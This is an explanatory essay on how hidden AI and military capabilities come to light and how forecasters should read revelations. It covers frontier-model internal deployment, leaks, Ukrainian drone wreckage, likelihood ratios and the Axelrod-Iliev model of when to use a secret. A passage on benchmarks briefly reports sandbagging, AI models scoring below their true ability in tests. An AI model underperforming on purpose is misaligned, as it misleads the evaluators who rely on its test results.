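# What wars and live deployments reveal about secret AI capabilities

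## How a capability stays hidden and how it becomes known

A hidden capability is something an AI system can do that the public does not yet know about. Companies have hidden capabilities whenever they are testing a new model, and armies have them whenever they are testing a weapon they want to keep secret. Some of these capabilities later become public, often abruptly, but it is hard to say how many stay hidden.

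On 5 December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its competitor OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each firm had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government before telling the public.

The public record, meaning everything an outsider can know about AI capabilities at a given date, was therefore incomplete in November 2026. The companies may hold many more results of this kind, or this may have been their only major secret, which came out within months because such secrets are hard to keep. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to settle somewhere between those two readings, and the choice also affects how they interpret long periods in which nothing surfaces.

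### From training to release

Most of the capabilities at issue belong to frontier models, which the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. Developers train such a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the model makes a mistake. This first stage takes weeks or months, and developers then refine the model for particular uses. They never write its abilities down as instructions, so they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do, and they can miss some of its abilities.

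Release means giving other people access, either by publishing the model's internal numbers for download or by letting customers use it over the internet. Before release there is usually a period of internal deployment, when only the company uses the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. That may well be the better definition for oversight, but the narrower one fits hidden capabilities better because outsiders can test a model they have access to.

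AI companies normally deploy new models internally first. Developers usually test and refine a working model for months before releasing it, according to the AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appear to have gone through such a period, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and a company may also never release a model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expected the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them.

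A company might have several reasons to hold a model back longer than testing requires. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025, focusing on models good enough to speed up AI research. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage, since selling the model would help rivals catch up. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot also run research. (One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researcher salary.) Six mentioned the risk that others would copy or misuse the model. But ten gave a financial reason to release, which is that companies that need to raise billions have to show investors products and revenue. Participants also expected insiders to leak and companies to boast.

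Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. This is a small group, drawn from 182 invitations, and they were making predictions about models that did not exist yet, so the list of pressures is probably more useful than these counts.

### Four dates

We can distinguish four dates for any capability: when it first exists, when someone first uses it, when insiders or governments learn of it, and when the public does. For example, a hypothetical company might have a new model that can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations.

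- **1 March:** training ends. The model has the ability, though nobody has tried it. The capability *exists*.
- **12 April:** an engineer has the model tidy up the control code for the company's own generators. Among hundreds of small edits it repairs a dangerous flaw, and nobody notices. This is the *first use*.
- **20 May:** testers run the model on similar code and see what it can do. Two weeks later the company tells the government. *Insiders and officials know*.
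- **15 September:** a newspaper prints a leaked memo. The *public knows*.
- **1 December:** the company releases the model.

The release lag, the time between when the model first has the capability and when the public gets access, is nine months. The reporting lag for the April repair, the time between when it happens and when the public learns of it, is about five months. A forecaster who relies only on newspapers will date the capability to September, six and a half months too late.

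A delay of six and a half months would matter little if it were the same for every capability, because a chart of AI progress would shift to the right but keep the correct slope. A delay that varies can distort the slope. If three capabilities from three different years all became public in the same autumn, the chart would show a burst of progress that came only from differences in how long each was kept secret.

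Real cases are messier than the invented one. Events can happen in a different order. A Chinese state-sponsored group, for example, used Anthropic's coding tool to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations before the company noticed. The date when a capability began to exist is also unclear, because a model's abilities are not fixed when training ends. Bengio and colleagues point out that the same model can do more when users give it more computing power per question, so it may gain a capability months after release without anyone modifying it.

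Outsiders often cannot establish the dates at all. In the cryptography case, the two companies are withholding their "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders don't know when the capability first existed and have only a vague idea of when officials learned of it. Governments may increasingly learn of capabilities before the public does, as a matter of routine. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to submit private quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

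### Who controls what surfaces

Capabilities surface by several routes, and a different party holds the key to each.

With **combat use**, the side that owns the weapon chooses the moment. It has less control over what onlookers learn, but they usually learn little, because an explosion looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The evidence that software had guided the drones came from the wreckage. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and each carried a small Nvidia computer. The computer in the drone that killed the three people was unencrypted, so investigators could read its terrain images and target-recognition code. The public learned of this in late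 August, about seven weeks after the strike.

When **captured hardware** reveals a capability, the captor therefore decides whether and when to make it public. Ukrainian investigators had found similar wreckage before the July strike, and officials decided when reporters could see it. Those officials have an obvious interest in the story, though the reporters themselves photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones. Ukraine's military intelligence service also chose to publish what it found inside the V2U, another Russian drone with AI targeting. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the service emphasized the foreign, mostly Chinese, components. Publishing puts pressure on suppliers, but secrecy would protect any countermeasure the captor had built from the find, so the published cases are unlikely to be all of them.

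Nobody controls an accidental **leak**. In March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. They included a draft announcement of a model named Claude Mythos, which the draft described as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. When Nolan asked, the company confirmed that the model existed and that selected customers were already trying it. The draft was part of a planned launch, so the leak revealed the model earlier than Anthropic intended. In a deliberate leak, an insider chooses what to release and when.

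A **detected attack** becomes known against the attacker's wishes. Whoever detects it, whether the victim, a security firm or the company whose model the attacker used, then decides whether to disclose it. In the case of the 30 organisations, Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and notified the targets.

In a **product launch**, the developer chooses the date and which test results to publish. This is the clearest form of selective disclosure, in which the holder chooses which capabilities to show, to whom and when. The developer can also announce a result without releasing the model, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2025 when it reported that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

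An **official warning** comes from a government, usually after private talks with whoever made the discovery. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three days before the companies' statement on cryptography, US agencies disclosed that AI firms had brought them findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when. Both statements gave outsiders information that several parties had agreed to release.

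### What forecasters go on in the meantime

Between revelations, forecasters depend on peacetime signals, meaning public evidence of capability from outside war or live use. Each can mislead, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

| Peacetime signal | One way it misleads | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a standard test for AI) | The model saw the test questions during training | Too high |
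| Research paper | The company holds back results that would help rivals | Too low |
| Demonstration | The presenter picks a task and setting that suit the system | Too high |
| Military exercise | Participants leave out equipment they want to hide from foreign observers | Too low |
| Budget | The decisive part is cheap, so no large sum appears | Too low |

The budget row covers cases like the Zaporizhzhia drones, where spending would not have revealed much because the computers cost a few hundred dollars each, though big spending with little to show for it is the more familiar failure. Trade rules would not have helped much either. Nvidia does not sell the device in Russia, but Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that buyers can find it on resale markets.

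Forecasters rely most on benchmarks, which can overstate or understate a system's ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems that do well in controlled tests often do worse in real conditions, where the task is untidy and things go wrong. This gap makes estimates too high, as does training on the test questions. Estimates can also be too low, because researchers have seen models in experiments score below their real ability, which they call sandbagging, and a tester who allows too little computing power will also get a low score.

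These errors probably don't cancel out, even roughly, because they concern different things. The evaluation gap concerns how useful a tested model is in practice. It doesn't cover models that outsiders cannot test, and Bengio and colleagues state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. So a chart of published scores can overstate what released models do in ordinary work while understating what the best existing model can do.

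### Secret, ignored or unadopted

People often call a capability secret when they simply hadn't heard of it. For example, a reader who learned from the Mythos leak that AI could find unknown flaws in real software was learning something already public. In February 2026, a month before the leak, OpenAI had publicly rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high capability" for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released the same week, could already find previously unknown flaws in software that was in use. Only the size of the next step was hidden. Someone surprised by the rest had missed public information, which is a reason to read more widely but not to raise their estimate of how much companies conceal.

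Other capabilities exist, and may even be well known, but hardly anyone has adopted them for normal operations. Common reasons are cost, unreliability and rules. Ukraine, for example, prohibits fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. A battlefield test of drones that target this way became public in June 2026, about two years after it took place, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes it as a one-off. A forecaster would be wrong to infer from the lack of autonomous drones in regular service that nobody can build them, or from a single successful test that an army is about to field thousands.

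### Holding a forecast as a probability

Forecasters state their beliefs as probabilities so they can adjust those beliefs by a definite amount in response to evidence. If a forecaster gives a claim a 20% probability, about one in five of the claims they rate at 20% should turn out true. When new evidence arrives, the forecaster estimates how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds.

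Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company has a model able to break a widely used cipher. The company then announces, without explanation, that it will replace the cipher in its own systems years ahead of schedule. The forecaster thinks this move is 60% likely if the company has the capability and 15% likely if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 makes them even, so the forecast rises to 50%.

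A second forecaster also starts at 20% but thinks companies routinely bring such plans forward for customers or regulators, and so puts 40% where the first put 15%. The ratio is now only 1.5, and the forecast rises to about 27%. Both forecasters did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how often companies make this kind of announcement when there is nothing behind it.

When a capability surfaces and the evidence for it is good, the probability that it exists rises to nearly 100%. How much the revelation should change estimates of what is still hidden depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the revelation was if companies and armies are holding back a great deal than if they are holding back very little.

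## Four views of what a sudden revelation shows

People who study AI companies and wars disagree about how much more likely a revelation is when a lot is hidden than when little is, and nobody can look up the answer. Few of them put the question in terms of likelihood ratios. Some think the companies' private models are well ahead of the public record and will pull further ahead. Others think important secrets get out within months. A number of military scholars think war mostly produces new capabilities and only occasionally reveals old ones. Some strategists think a revelation is often a message, so what surfaces depends on what the sender wants. A person could reasonably hold two or three of these views at once.

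### The private lead is large and may grow

Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya, two AI policy researchers, made this case in AI Frontiers in August 2025. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5, but the public would have to wait months for the model that had reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. Even a forecaster who tested GPT-5 perfectly that month could have underestimated the best AI's mathematical ability.

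Delaney and Acharya expected the gap to widen, mainly because once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, its developer may gain more by using it privately than by selling it to rivals. Google was already encouraging its engineers to use an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's data, and AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code.

Faster progress could also widen the gap, even if companies became no more secretive. Delaney and Acharya cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a company seven months ahead of the public has a model that can handle tasks twice as long. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to three and a half months, the same lead would mean tasks four times as long.

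They concluded that some important systems might never be released, and that policymakers were "flying blind". Someone who agrees would think the cryptography announcement of December 2026 revealed one of many hidden capabilities, and would raise their estimates of what unreleased models can do in other fields. They would also give little weight to a year without such announcements, because they would expect that whether or not hidden capabilities existed.

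The interviews by Field and colleagues give this view some support. Half of the participants with a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal. A larger share, 17 of all 25, made the weaker prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. By "internal", participants generally meant hidden from the public, but not necessarily from governments.

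One participant described how a company could release a model and still keep its lead. The company would train a large model, keep it private, and use its outputs to train cheaper models for sale, a technique called distillation. Outsiders would see a product launch and might think the release lag had ended, even though the stronger model was still unreleased.

This evidence is weaker than a measurement. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories, and another reader might have put one or two people in different ones. Delaney and Acharya were arguing for better security and more disclosure, which a large hidden frontier would help to justify. They gave examples of the gap but did not estimate its size.

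### Little of importance stays secret for long

In *How useful is the information you get* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to estimate how useful a frontier AI company's private information is. Shlegeris imagined choosing between a job at such a company, with the usual access to its private information, and a crystal ball showing everything an outside researcher would know a certain number of months from now. Shlegeris estimated that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball showed 2.5 months ahead. The company employees Shlegeris asked gave a similar median.

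The main reason is competition. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. Shlegeris thinks the company probably can't risk delays like that any more, because its lead has shrunk. Even Anthropic, which at the time had no plans to release Mythos, published test results one month after deploying it internally. Employees also know less than outsiders might imagine, because they mostly see their own company's secrets, and sometimes only some of them.

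Shlegeris also points out that people can be surprised when nobody has hidden anything. The reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who built it and others who had talked to similar chatbots. A forecaster who took that surprise as a sign of large hidden capabilities would have been wrong.

Rivals also limit how long a capability stays secret. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how long open models, which anyone can download, took to match the first closed model of each era. The researchers ran the models on benchmarks chosen for that era and combined the scores. Open models took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current era of AI agents, one took only 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that "nothing stays secret forever"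 and that the only question is how long a secret lasts.

But their measurement starts when the closed model is released, so it shows how quickly rivals copy a model they can use and study. Copying a model that is never released is presumably harder. Benchmark scores may also overstate how capable the imitators are. The SemiAnalysis team still prefers Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work over an open model that may score higher.

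Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies could hold back for long even if they wanted to. Investors want revenue, and as one startup founder put it, "holding a model back is expensive". Four participants said that AI companies know little about most other industries, so they have a lot to gain by selling to people who do. Seven thought governments might step in, and one of them expected the FBI to raid a company that tried to keep such a system to itself. Three said knowledge would spread anyway, through employees changing jobs, spies, or rivals making the same discovery.

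The cryptography case fits this quite well. Two companies made the discovery separately, so neither could have kept the subject to itself for long. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also mentions earlier hints, in vague social media posts by employees and researchers who said they had seen the findings. Still, the public learned only that a secret existed, and the companies have yet to name the affected algorithms. Leaks and boasting may reveal that a capability exists much sooner than they reveal its details.

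There are other reasons to be careful with the figure of 2.5 months. Shlegeris often hears gossip from company researchers, so the figure would be higher for someone who relies on newspapers. It also covers everything relevant to AI safety, including how companies train models to behave, and Shlegeris rates early knowledge of capabilities as only the second most important kind. One commenter on Shlegeris's post had the impression that companies had successfully kept many trade secrets from the wider research world, but couldn't reconcile this with how close open models seemed to be, and suggested that the secrets might not matter that much.

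Shlegeris's disagreement with Delaney and Acharya is partly about timing. Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, but thinks it could grow a lot once AI systems are speeding up AI research and one company pulls clearly ahead. That company would be under less pressure to release anything. "When information matters most, AI companies might also be at their most secretive." So a revelation that should have moved a forecast by a few months in 2025 might justify a larger revision later. The two sides could agree on that and still disagree about whether the change has already begun.

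### War creates capabilities more often than it unveils them

Revelations about AI capabilities come from battlefields as well as from AI companies. Many of the scholars who have studied the war in Ukraine describe armies developing capabilities as they fight, more than revealing ones they had kept secret.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, summarised the case for continuity in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). He accepts that some of the tools are new but argues that the results mostly aren't, because armies adapt in ways that reduce the tools' effect. The United States gave Ukraine long-range guided rockets in June 2022, for example, and by the following summer Russia was routinely jamming the satellite signals that guided them. The most important adaptations are often simpler, such as spreading out, taking cover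 and hiding.

Biddle tests this against older wars. Germany lost 113% of its starting number of tanks in 1943 alone, and Britain lost 98% in four days at Amiens in 1918, yet few people called the tank obsolete then. Russia and Ukraine each lost a smaller share, though still more than half, in the first year and a half of their war, and many people took this as a sign that the tank was finished. For artillery, Biddle estimates about eight Russian casualties per hundred Ukrainian rounds, drones included, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. The increase roughly follows a century-long trend.

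The artillery figure depends on two uncertain numbers. Biddle assumes that artillery causes 85% of Russian casualties, and he takes the casualty total from Ukraine's defence ministry. The ministry has an obvious reason to overstate Russian losses, but a lower total would bring the figure closer to those of the world wars and so strengthen the argument.

However, Biddle writes mostly about what new weapons achieve, and a weapon kept secret until a war could still achieve little. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, covers more of where the weapons came from. Volunteers bought, modified and built many of the drones from commercial parts. Ukrainians began crashing small racing drones into Russian targets, and Russian forces copied the idea in time to use it against Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023. The parts were on open sale, so a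 new idea on one side soon reached the other. The new element was mainly how the drones were used, which people worked out during the war.

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, has the most developed account of this learning. In *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies*, he says that neither side had significant quantities of drones when the full-scale invasion began. CNAS credits Russia with a larger stock of military drones but agrees about the improvised ones. In *Adaptation War* (2025), written for the American think tank SCSP, Ryan describes a slow start followed by faster and faster change as both armies "learned to learn". If he is right, a forecaster who failed to predict a weapon that appeared in the war's third year may not have overlooked anything, because the weapon had not yet been developed.

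Peacetime signals can still be useful. Ryan also writes that wartime adaptation is "founded on peacetime innovation", and thinks the learning habits an army forms in peacetime strongly affect how it performs later. A forecaster might therefore do better to study how quickly an army absorbs new ideas than to guess what it has in storage. A surprise on the battlefield would then be a reason to expect faster change, but only weak evidence of large secret arsenals.

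Other experts see a sharper break. Michael Horowitz says in *Autonomous Ukraine*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that the war "revealed" an era of mass in warfare, in which millions of drones fly across the battlefield. But that is mostly a claim about how much drones matter, and it could be true even if nobody had been hiding them.

A bigger problem for this view is that its evidence is old. Biddle was writing in 2023. In February 2024 CNAS judged that AI was probably playing only a limited role in the war, but that drones might revolutionise war as they became more autonomous. In January 2026 *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) was still discussing why full autonomy had not appeared. The drones without antennas struck Zaporizhzhia six months later. We may not learn much from the earlier, human-piloted drones about how software-guided ones came about.

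### What surfaces is often a message

Strategists who study military secrecy start from the holder's choice to reveal a capability or conceal it. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, described the American policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) quotes him and explains that a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, but some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them.

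Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, gives examples of governments that switched from hiding new weapons to showing them. China long concealed its new weapons to avoid provoking a response, then began to display them, including an anti-ship missile first paraded in 2015. Vladimir Putin used digital animations in a 2018 speech to present a series of new nuclear delivery systems. Western analysts learned something about the weapons from these displays, and also learned that China and Russia now wanted others to see that they had them.

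A country can use a revelation to exaggerate its capabilities. Mahnken, who headed a US defence think tank, recommends that the United States consider hinting at breakthroughs it may not have made, or showing off technology it has abandoned, so that rivals waste money on countermeasures. The possible channels include "leaked" press stories, so a leak may be deliberate. Mahnken also warns that Chinese and Russian weapons may be less impressive than they appear.

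A message can also leave out the most important part. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know that its stealth aircraft worked but, by Green and Long's account, fed the Soviets false information about how the technology worked. The companies similarly announced the cryptographic weaknesses but kept the methods private, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). They had a good and honest reason, since publishing the methods would help attackers.

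If states choose what to reveal, outsiders will see an unrepresentative selection. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* finds that states are more likely to signal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the rival might struggle to counter it, so capabilities that are unique and easy to counter tend to stay hidden. Footage from the front is also selective. CNAS notes that almost all the drone videos from Ukraine show successful strikes, because both sides post them to influence opinion. The videos prove that a type of drone has hit a type of target, but nobody can work out a success rate from them.

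Mahnken adds that a state that repeatedly hides weapons and then reveals them can gain a reputation for having more hidden. A forecaster who responds to a revelation by assuming a large hidden stock may be reacting as the state hoped.

The evidence for this view is suggestive but hard to check. Mahnken relies on public documents and does not judge whether they are true. Green and Long often write "allegedly", and part of their stealth story comes from a man who says he helped design the deception. It's also easy to take the view too far. Nobody at Anthropic chose to leave the Mythos announcement where anyone could find it, and Russia presumably did not want investigators to read the code on its drone. Someone may still have decided when the public would hear about such discoveries, but the sender's motives explain much less in these cases.

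### Where the views part

The four views lead to different answers on five questions.

1. **When do holders reveal what they have?** Shlegeris and Cloutier and colleagues see competition as the main force, which gives companies little choice. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to hold on to a model when it is worth more to them inside. For Mahnken and for Green and Long, holders reveal a capability when they want to change what someone else does.

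2. **How large is the private lead?** It could be a couple of months of useful information, or a gap that is growing and that outsiders cannot measure. Both could be true at once if progress is fast enough, because two months would then contain a lot of progress.

3. **Does war reveal capabilities or create them?** Ryan and CNAS put most of the weight on learning during the war. Work's policy of concealing for "war-fighting advantage" implies that at least some capabilities are waiting for one. The answer may well differ between a cheap drone and a cyber weapon.

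4. **Is what surfaces representative of what exists?** If nearly everything comes out within months, the public record is late but otherwise fair. If holders choose what to show, it could be wrong in either direction, with bluffs included and the best capabilities missing.

5. **How far should a surprise move a forecast?** Someone persuaded by Delaney and Acharya would raise their estimates for many fields at once, while someone persuaded by Shlegeris would move them forward by a few months. A follower of Ryan would expect armies to learn faster from now on. A follower of Mahnken would first ask who wanted the capability known, and might then hardly move at all.

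## When it pays to use, reveal or keep a secret capability

A government that can read a rival's coded messages takes a risk each time it acts on one, because the rival may wonder how it knew and change the code. Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, saw the same problem with double agents, spies and new weapons. Using a means of surprise may destroy it, so its holder has to decide whether the current event is important enough to risk losing it. When Axelrod wrote, historians were still arguing over whether Britain had left Coventry exposed to a German air raid in order to keep its codebreaking secret.

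A rational holder waits to use a secret until the stakes are high, meaning that the holder would gain a lot by using it then. But waiting also has a downside, which Axelrod illustrated with a dice game in which players pay to keep waiting for a good roll. On average, a player who accepts any roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or better wins $8.25, and one who insists on a six loses $3.

Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents "just when the stakes get large". For example, an analyst who has found a rival's radio traffic truthful for ten years without a crisis will probably trust it when a crisis comes. But a rival who was saving a deception for a crisis would also have sent truthful messages for those ten years. Axelrod added that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception, presumably because people who can see more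 put more trust in what they see.

### A formula for patience

In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev applied the idea to cyberattacks in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They consider someone who knows a way into a rival's computers and must choose when to use it. The choice depends partly on the secret's persistence, which is the chance that it still works next year if unused, and its stealth, which is the chance that it still works next year if used. The holder knows this year's stakes and how often stakes of each size come up, but not next year's stakes. So the best policy is to use the secret whenever the stakes reach a set threshold.

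The value of the secret is then:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

- **V** is what the secret is worth to its holder, counting all future uses.
- **s** is this year's stakes, and **T** is the threshold.
- **Pr(s ≥ T)** is the chance that this year's stakes reach the threshold.
- **G(T)** is the average gain in the years when they do.
- **w** is the discount factor. At 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today.
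- **P** is persistence, and **S** is stealth.

The first half of the formula covers the years when the holder acts, gains G(T), and keeps the secret with probability S. The second half covers the years when the holder waits and keeps it with probability P. V appears on both sides because a holder whose secret survives is back in the same position a year later. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

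Using the secret lowers its chance of survival from P to S, which reduces the holder's future value by w(P − S)V. That loss is the best threshold, so the secret is worth using whenever this year's stakes are at least that large.

Axelrod and Iliev work through a case in which a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the secret halves its chance of survival, so S = P/2. If P is 0.8 and the threshold is 3, four of the six rolls reach the threshold and they average 4.5, so the numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, which makes V about 5.77. Using the secret lowers its expected future value by 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the holder should use it on a roll of 3 but not on a 2.

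The table gives the value of the secret for each threshold, with the best policy in bold. In the last column, the six rolls are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

| Lowest roll the holder acts on | Ordinary die, P = 0.1 | Ordinary die, P = 0.8 | Ordinary die, P = 1.0 | Skewed stakes, P = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.66** | 5.47 | 6.36 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 3.19 | **5.77** | 7.50 | 25.0 |
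| 4 | 2.68 | 5.43 | **7.69** | 28.7 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 4.58 | 7.33 | **32.0** |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 | 30.5 |

A secret that will probably be useless next year is worth using today however low the stakes, while one that would last forever if left unused is worth saving until the stakes reach 4. Greater stealth lowers the threshold. If persistence stays at 0.8 while stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1, because using the secret is then no more likely to lose it than leaving it unused.

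### What a quiet peacetime tells an observer

Axelrod and Iliev also consider skewed stakes, because the biggest events in international politics matter far more than typical ones. With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a persistence of 1.0 and a stealth of 0.5, the holder of a secret does best by waiting for stakes of at least 16. Using the secret means giving up 14.4 in future value, so stakes of 8 don't justify it.

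Suppose peacetime stakes never go above 8. The holder then does nothing while peace lasts, so an observer sees exactly what they would see if the capability did not exist. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the silence should not change a forecast. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that nobody should judge their own vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate.

But this result depends on crises being frequent. With a die, stakes of 16 or more come up one year in three. Suppose instead that they come up one year in twenty, and the other nineteen years are split evenly among stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The best threshold drops to 8, because the holder would otherwise wait too long for a crisis. An observer would then see the capability used in peacetime about one year in four, so a long period without use would be fairly good evidence that it didn't exist. For the holder to wait through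 every peacetime year, the average crisis would have to be worth about 44, more than five times the best peacetime opportunity. A war over national survival might well be worth that much, but a border dispute might not.

When the stakes are constant, the holder of a secret capability has no reason to wait. If the secret is worth 10 every year, with the same persistence and stealth, using it from now on gives a total value of about 18.2, compared with 16.4 for starting next year. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals with stolen credit card details, who have no special occasion to wait for. If such a group had a powerful new tool, victims would probably notice fairly soon.

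### Stuxnet, and whether anyone can estimate the numbers

Axelrod and Iliev tested the formula on Stuxnet, a computer worm that got into the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. The worm's stealth was good. It made some centrifuges speed up in short, damaging bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it went undetected for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev think its persistence was probably low, because it relied on four unknown software flaws and a repair to any of them could have spoiled it. The stakes were high, since delaying Iran was worth much more before it could build a nuclear weapon than after. All three factors favour using the worm as soon as possible, which is apparently what the attackers did.

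The estimate of persistence is uncertain. Axelrod and Iliev themselves cite evidence that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers. If Stuxnet's four flaws were equally hard to find, there was a more than 80% chance that all four would have gone undiscovered by others for three years. The worm attacked different software, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that persistence was closer to high than low.

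In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin estimated a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.8 from the same description. Taken literally, those numbers mean the worm was four times as likely to survive if the attackers used it as if they left it alone, which can't be right. Outsiders clearly lack good estimates, though the attackers may have had much better ones.

Paulson and Griffin object mainly to how the formula treats stakes. They argue that politicians in a polarised setting treat every situation as high-stakes, and that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, whereas the formula draws each year's stakes independently. The formula also leaves out losses, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany discovered the alleged American tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. Axelrod and Iliev had already conceded some of this, saying that researchers most needed to learn to estimate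 gains and losses, and that over short periods the stakes might well depend on what came before.

In Paulson and Griffin's own version, a holder whose gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily should either use a cyber weapon at once or never use it. When they let the gains vary unpredictably, the best time to use it could be almost any date. With large swings, immediate use was best for Stuxnet only about 35% of the time. But their version requires forecasting future gains and losses, which seems no easier than forecasting the stakes.

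Small errors in estimating persistence can matter a great deal to an observer. In the skewed example, lowering persistence from 0.9 to 0.8 while stealth stays at 0.5 moves the best threshold from 16 to 8, so a holder who would never act in peacetime sometimes does. But at a persistence of 0.9, a holder who chooses 8 instead of 16 loses only about 2% of the secret's value, so even a careful holder could easily choose the worse threshold.

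Real holders of a capability also seem to misjudge when to use it. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals. It supplied 97% of the world's exports of them, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines and factories outside China, so the threat would never work as well again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved it for something more important.

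In their remaining cases, they partly infer the holder's situation from what it did. Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in haste, so it presumably felt that the stakes were high. China spied on American firms when the stakes were moderate, so it may have expected its methods to go out of date soon, or to escape notice. These explanations are plausible, but a theory that can explain early use in three different ways is hard to prove wrong. The formula is best used to work out whether persistence, stealth and skewed stakes push a holder towards using a capability or waiting, but an outsider can't use it to decide how many years without visible use to ignore.

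### Reasons to show a capability in peacetime

The holder of a secret capability can show it to someone, as well as use it or keep it in reserve. Axelrod noted one reason to exploit a secret during a long peace. If the secret loses value over time, much of that value will be gone before the next important event, so the holder may do better to use it now to influence what the rival spends on defence.

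Green and Long developed the case for revealing secret capabilities, although most of the literature saw few reasons to do so. Their two conditions were that the holder could duplicate the capability and that the rival would struggle to counter it. Both fit the same calculation, in which the expected loss from revealing a secret is the drop in the secret's chance of surviving multiplied by its value. The drop is small if the rival can't respond, and the holder has less to lose if it has a substitute.

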